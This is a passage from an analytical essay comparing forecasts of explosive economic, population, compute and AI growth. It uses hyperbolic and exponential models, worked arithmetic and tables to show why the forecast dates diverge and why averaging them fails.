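Forecasts with similar dates can conflict. Korotayev expects the pace of change to be slowing in the 2030s, while Kurzweil expects it to be rising steeply towards 2045. Johansen and Sornette date their change of regime to 2052, only five years after Roodman's median. But they suspect the change began around 1970, whereas growth in Roodman's equation tends to accelerate until the end.

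Kendiukhov distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. He prefers the strong definition because people can't agree on a threshold, and infinity is above any threshold they might choose. In his example, the weak singularity comes after 10 years and the strong one after 12, so the choice of definition makes little difference there.

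The gap between Cotra and Nordhaus is harder to explain, because they forecast nearly the same event fifty years apart. Cotra's calculation dates the year when someone can afford to train a transformative model, and the economy might take decades to respond. But Open Philanthropy, where she did the work, described her transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20% to 30% a year, close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, and put the chance of it by 2050 at about 50%. The two forecasts don't flatly contradict each other, since Cotra left a chance of about 20% that transformative AI would come after 2100.

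Giving two models the same endpoint can also push their dates further apart. On a hyperbola, growth reaches a rate G when 1/(k·G) years remain before output becomes infinite. With Roodman's k of 0.55, growth reaches 20% about 1/(0.55 × 0.2) = 9 years before that point, in about 2038. Using this date widens the gap between Roodman and Nordhaus from 53 years to 62.

### One economy under four growth laws

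In the next table, world output starts out growing at g = 3% a year in 2026, and only the feedback exponent k varies. In the hyperbolic rows, output becomes infinite after 1/(k·g) years, which is 66.7 years when k is 0.5 and 33.3 years when k is 1. It reaches M times today's level after (1 − M^(−k)) / (k·g) years. In the exponential row, reaching that level takes ln(M) / ln(1.03) years.

| Growth law | Output is 10 times larger | Output is 1,000 times larger | Growth reaches 20% a year | Output is infinite |
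|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (k = 0) | 2104 | 2260 | Never | Never |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 2095 | 2192 | 2309 | 2359 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 2072 | 2091 | 2083 | 2093 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2056 | 2059 | 2054 | 2059 |

For a tenfold rise in output, the four growth laws give dates within 48 years of one another. For infinite output, three of them give 2059, 2093 and 2359, and the fourth never reaches it. The choice of law therefore matters most when the endpoint is far away, and its contribution to the disagreement can't be given as a fixed number of years.

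All four rows have the same growth rate today, so today's growth can't be used to tell which one is right. Kendiukhov makes this point about his own model, in which AI progress looks exponential until machines take over the engineering. Whatever law applies after that, its constant can be chosen to fit the present trend.

Ten more years of data might not settle the disagreement either. By 2036, growth would be 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.5% or 4.3% a year, depending on the row. Average growth in Roodman's series has varied from one decade to another by more than the spread between these rates, without following any of these curves.

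Old data do not separate the laws much better. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with two hyperbolas. The curve with k = 0.5 fits best, but the one with k = 1 also fits closely. From the same starting growth rate, the wait until the singularity is twice as long with k = 0.5 as with k = 1.

### When the endpoint matters

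Under exponential growth, the cost of a higher endpoint depends on the growth rate. Multiplying the endpoint by 1,000 adds ln(1,000) / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth a year | Example | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | World output | 234 |
| 38% | Top of the range for digital storage in Gillings and colleagues | 21 |
| 59% | Processor speed in Kendiukhov's example | 15 |
| Tenfold | Roughly the measured growth of effective compute | 3 |

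If effective compute keeps growing at its current rate, a 1,000-fold error in the estimated requirement shifts a forecast based on compute by only three years, but the same error shifts a forecast based on world output by much more.

The dates from hyperbolic models hardly depend on the endpoint once it is high. In the example with k = 0.5, output reaches a thousand times its starting level after 65 years and a million times that level two years later. With k = 1, going from a thousand times to a million times takes 12 days. The choice among lower endpoints still matters, since with k = 0.5 output doubles by 2046 but doesn't reach ten times its starting level until 2072.

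Even when growth is exponential and fast, the choice of endpoint can move the date by more than a century. Gillings and colleagues compare digital storage with three biological quantities. One copy of every living person's genome would take up about 10^19 bytes, a five-hundredth of the digital storage that existed in 2014. The memory of all human brains, at an estimated 10^12 bytes each, comes to 7.2 × 10^21 bytes, or 1.4 times the storage of 2014. All the DNA on Earth holds about 10^15 times as much as the brains. At 38% growth a year, storage passed the genomes in about 1995 and the brains in about 2015, but would not match all the DNA until 2124, 129 years after it passed the genomes.

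Vopson's *The world's data explained* gives a similar pair of dates. If the world's production of data grew by 50% a year, the power needed would exceed the world's present consumption in about 110 years, and the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms on Earth in about 150. The power requirement is a reason to doubt that the growth would last until the second date.

### The growth rate and the years used to measure it

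On Roodman's fitted curve, world output grows by 6.6% a year in 2019, more than twice the measured rate. If k stays at 0.55 but growth starts at the actual 3% in 2026, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.03) = 61 years, in 2087, which is 40 years later than on the fitted curve.

It also explains much of the disagreement with Nordhaus. The time growth takes to rise from 3% to 20% is

(1/k) × (1/0.03 − 1/0.20) = 28.3/k

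| Version of Roodman's model | Growth reaches 20% a year |
|---|---|
| k = 0.55, growth rate from the fitted curve | 2038 |
| k = 0.55, growth of 3% in 2026 | 2078 |
| k = 0.43, growth of 3% in 2026 | 2092 |

The k of 0.43 also comes from Roodman, from the version that uses every year since 1950 instead of every tenth year. With that value and the measured growth rate, a model known for an early date gives a date within eight years of Nordhaus's 2100, inside his margin of 20 years.

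The match doesn't confirm either date. Nordhaus extends a straight line through capital's share of American income, a method unrelated to the hyperbola. Starting the hyperbola at 3% also makes it fit past growth poorly. With k = 0.55 and 3% growth today, the curve implies growth of about 1.5% a year in 1966, when the actual rate was about 5%. No single hyperbola fits both the long acceleration and the slowdown since the 1960s, so a modeller has to choose which one to fit.

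The last year of data has a similar effect. Bellina and colleagues refitted the population curve with k = 1, nearly the same exponent that von Foerster and his co-authors had found. Using data up to 2020 instead of 1958 moves the singular year from 2026 to 2084. For world output with k = 0.5, they get 2048 from data up to 2018, and they cite an earlier estimate of 2005 from the same kind of curve. In both cases the predicted date has stayed a few decades past the end of the data.

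### Feedback and bottlenecks

Whether k is above zero depends on what an economy can build with its own output. In Roodman's example, an economy that reinvests in labour, capital, skills and technology multiplies its output by 36 in two generations. If technology stays fixed and the economy reinvests in the other three at the same rate, output only doubles each generation and never reaches a singularity.

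Davidson uses the same idea to explain both the acceleration over the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the past 150, since labour stopped growing with output after the demographic transition. Economists who expect steady growth and those who expect an explosion can therefore agree about the past and the equations, but they disagree about whether AI will make labour something an economy can accumulate.

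A bottleneck can leave a model with no date at all. In the example that starts with 3% growth and k = 0.5, growth reaches 20% in 2083, when output is (0.20/0.03)² = 44 times today's level. If people must still do a share f of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even unlimited machine work raises output by at most a factor of (1/f)². That limit is above 44 only if f is below 15%.

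So if people kept 10% of the tasks, growth might still reach 20%, but not if they kept 20% of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.33 the critical share is about 8%, and with 0.71 it is about 33%. These figures overstate the share people could keep without preventing explosive growth, because growth would slow before output hit the ceiling. But they also leave out improvements in the work people still do, which would raise the ceiling over time.

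Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The table of growth laws supports this only over long periods. With k at 0.1, growth eventually explodes but doesn't reach 20% until 2309, so weak feedback barely changes a forecast for this century.

### How far each family's date can move

In the table below, "published" dates come from the modellers, and "calculated" dates come from applying the waiting-time formulas to the modellers' inputs or to later measurements. Each row gives the input that has moved that family's date most, excluding changes of endpoint and cases in which the event never happens.

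| Model family | Event | Input | Range of the input | Range of dates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Infinite population | Data and feedback exponent | Data to 1958 with k = 1.01, or to 2019 with k = 0.56 | 2026 to 2175 | Published |
| Historical milestones | Singular year of the curve | Choice of events and fitting method | Panov's list refitted, or phases of production that include four predicted ones | 2016 to 2106 | Published |
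| World output, one hyperbola | Infinite output | Growth rate today | 6.6% from the fitted curve, or 3% as measured | 2047 to 2087 | 2047 published, 2087 calculated |
| World output, successive eras | A faster era begins | Length of an era and number of eras counted | Hanson's alternatives | 1963 to 2162 | Published |
| Stored information | Storage matches all DNA | Growth of storage | 38% to 17% a year | 2124 to 2244 | Calculated |
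| Training computation | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | Growth of effective compute | 10.7 to 2.5 times a year | 2032 to 2050 | Calculated |
| AI that improves AI | Infinite machine intelligence | Feedback exponent | 1 to 0.1 | 2032 to 2052 | Calculated |
| Capital's share of income | Economic growth passes 20% a year | Yearly rise in the share | 0.47 to 0.2 percentage points | 2100 to 2215 | Calculated |

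The arithmetic for the calculated dates is:

- World output: 1/(0.55 × 0.03) = 61 years from 2026.
- Stored information: ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1.38) = 110 years from 2014, or ln(1.68 × 10^15) / ln(1.17) = 223 years from 2021.
- Training computation: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 12 years from 2020, or 12 / log₁₀(2.5) = 30 years.
- AI that improves AI: 10 years to match people, plus 1/(1 × 0.462) = 2 years or 1/(0.1 × 0.462) = 22 years, all counted from 2020.
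- Capital's share: 40/0.47 = 85 years from 2015, or 40/0.2 = 200 years.

Four of the eight ranges are more than a century wide, so a single family of models can produce as much disagreement as the whole list of forecasts. The range for training computation looks narrow only because it reflects a change to only one input. Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings, which change several inputs, give 2090 and 2040.

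The two ends of a range are not equally believable. Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed, while storage and world output have grown more slowly than their models required. Using the measured rates moves the date for affordable training from about 2050 to 2032, for infinite output from about 2047 to 2087, and for storage from about 2126 to 2244. Better data have therefore widened the spread from roughly 80 years to more than 200, as one would expect if the quantities are growing for different reasons.

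### Precise dates and close fits

A margin of error usually measures how well the data determine a curve whose form the modeller has already chosen, so a small margin can be weak evidence that the date is right. Two studies of world population give dates 91 years apart. Bellina and colleagues give 2084, with a margin of 0.6 years, and Roodman gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Bellina and colleagues fixed k at 1 and forced the curve through the population of 2020, whereas Roodman estimated k from the data and allowed for random shocks. Bellina and colleagues' margin is narrower because their assumptions are stricter.

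The more precise estimate also fails a simple check. Bellina and colleagues calculate that their curve adds about 120 million people a year. They consider this consistent with the real increase of about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023, but it is 60% too high. A hyperbola of the same form that started with the real increase would reach infinity after 7,790 million / 75 million = 104 years, in 2124, which is 40 years after their date.

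Their date for world output has a margin of 0.4 years, but the solution they fitted omits a factor of one half that belongs in it when k is 0.5. They report that the curve implies growth of about 3.6% in 2018, close to the actual 3%. By the waiting-time formula, however, a singularity in 2048 requires growth of 1/(0.5 × 27.7) = 7.2% a year, and growth of 3.6% would move the date to 2073. The apparent agreement with Roodman's 2047 is therefore weak support for either date, especially since both rely on Maddison's estimates of past output.

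A curve can fit past data closely and still be useless outside the period they cover. Bellina and colleagues mention that von Foerster's equation, run backwards to a population of one, puts the first human nearly 200 billion years ago, although the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

Roodman's model is a better test because it gives probabilities. Observed output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. Yet Roodman reports that the median simulation reaches infinite output in 1527. A model can therefore match past output closely and still leave the date of the explosion uncertain by centuries, until the modeller takes into account that it hadn't happened by 2019.

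Roodman also fitted the model to data starting a million years ago. From that starting point, the fitted model gives a 98% chance that output would never explode, which would make the rise of civilisation a lucky accident. Starting from the output of 2019, the same fit makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2060. Two versions with very different accounts of the distant past can therefore produce dates only 13 years apart, which makes similar dates poor evidence that a model's explanation is right.

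Modellers also choose which curves to try. Sandberg warns that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. A good fit then shows that a singularity is consistent with the data, but not that the model fits better than the curves nobody tried.

### Why averaging the dates doesn't help

Averaging often improves forecasts of the same event, because errors in different directions cancel out. The eight main forecasts don't all predict the same event. The events include an infinite population, a slowdown in history, an affordable training run and a very large amount of storage. The average date is 2060, taking 2028 for Korotayev, 2052 for Cotra and 2100 for Nordhaus, but none of the forecasts gives that date, and it doesn't estimate when any particular event will happen.

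The average also depends on which forecasts someone includes. The DNA forecast isn't about AI capabilities or economic growth, but leaving it out moves the average from 2060 to 2050. Leaving out the 1960 population forecast, which has already failed, would make the average later. Both exclusions are reasonable, but neither makes the average a better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

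Even forecasts of the same event can be impossible to average. If one model predicts that growth will reach 20% in 2054 and another predicts that it never will, there is no date halfway between them. Someone who finds the two models equally plausible, and treats each one's timing as certain, should assign a 50% chance to growth reaching 20% by 2054 and a 50% chance to it never doing so.

Probabilities for a shared event can be combined in this way, but the weights need care. Roodman's paper, Johansen and Sornette's paper, and the 1960 article all use hyperbolas and estimates of ancient population. Treating them as three independent estimates would mostly count one assumption three times.
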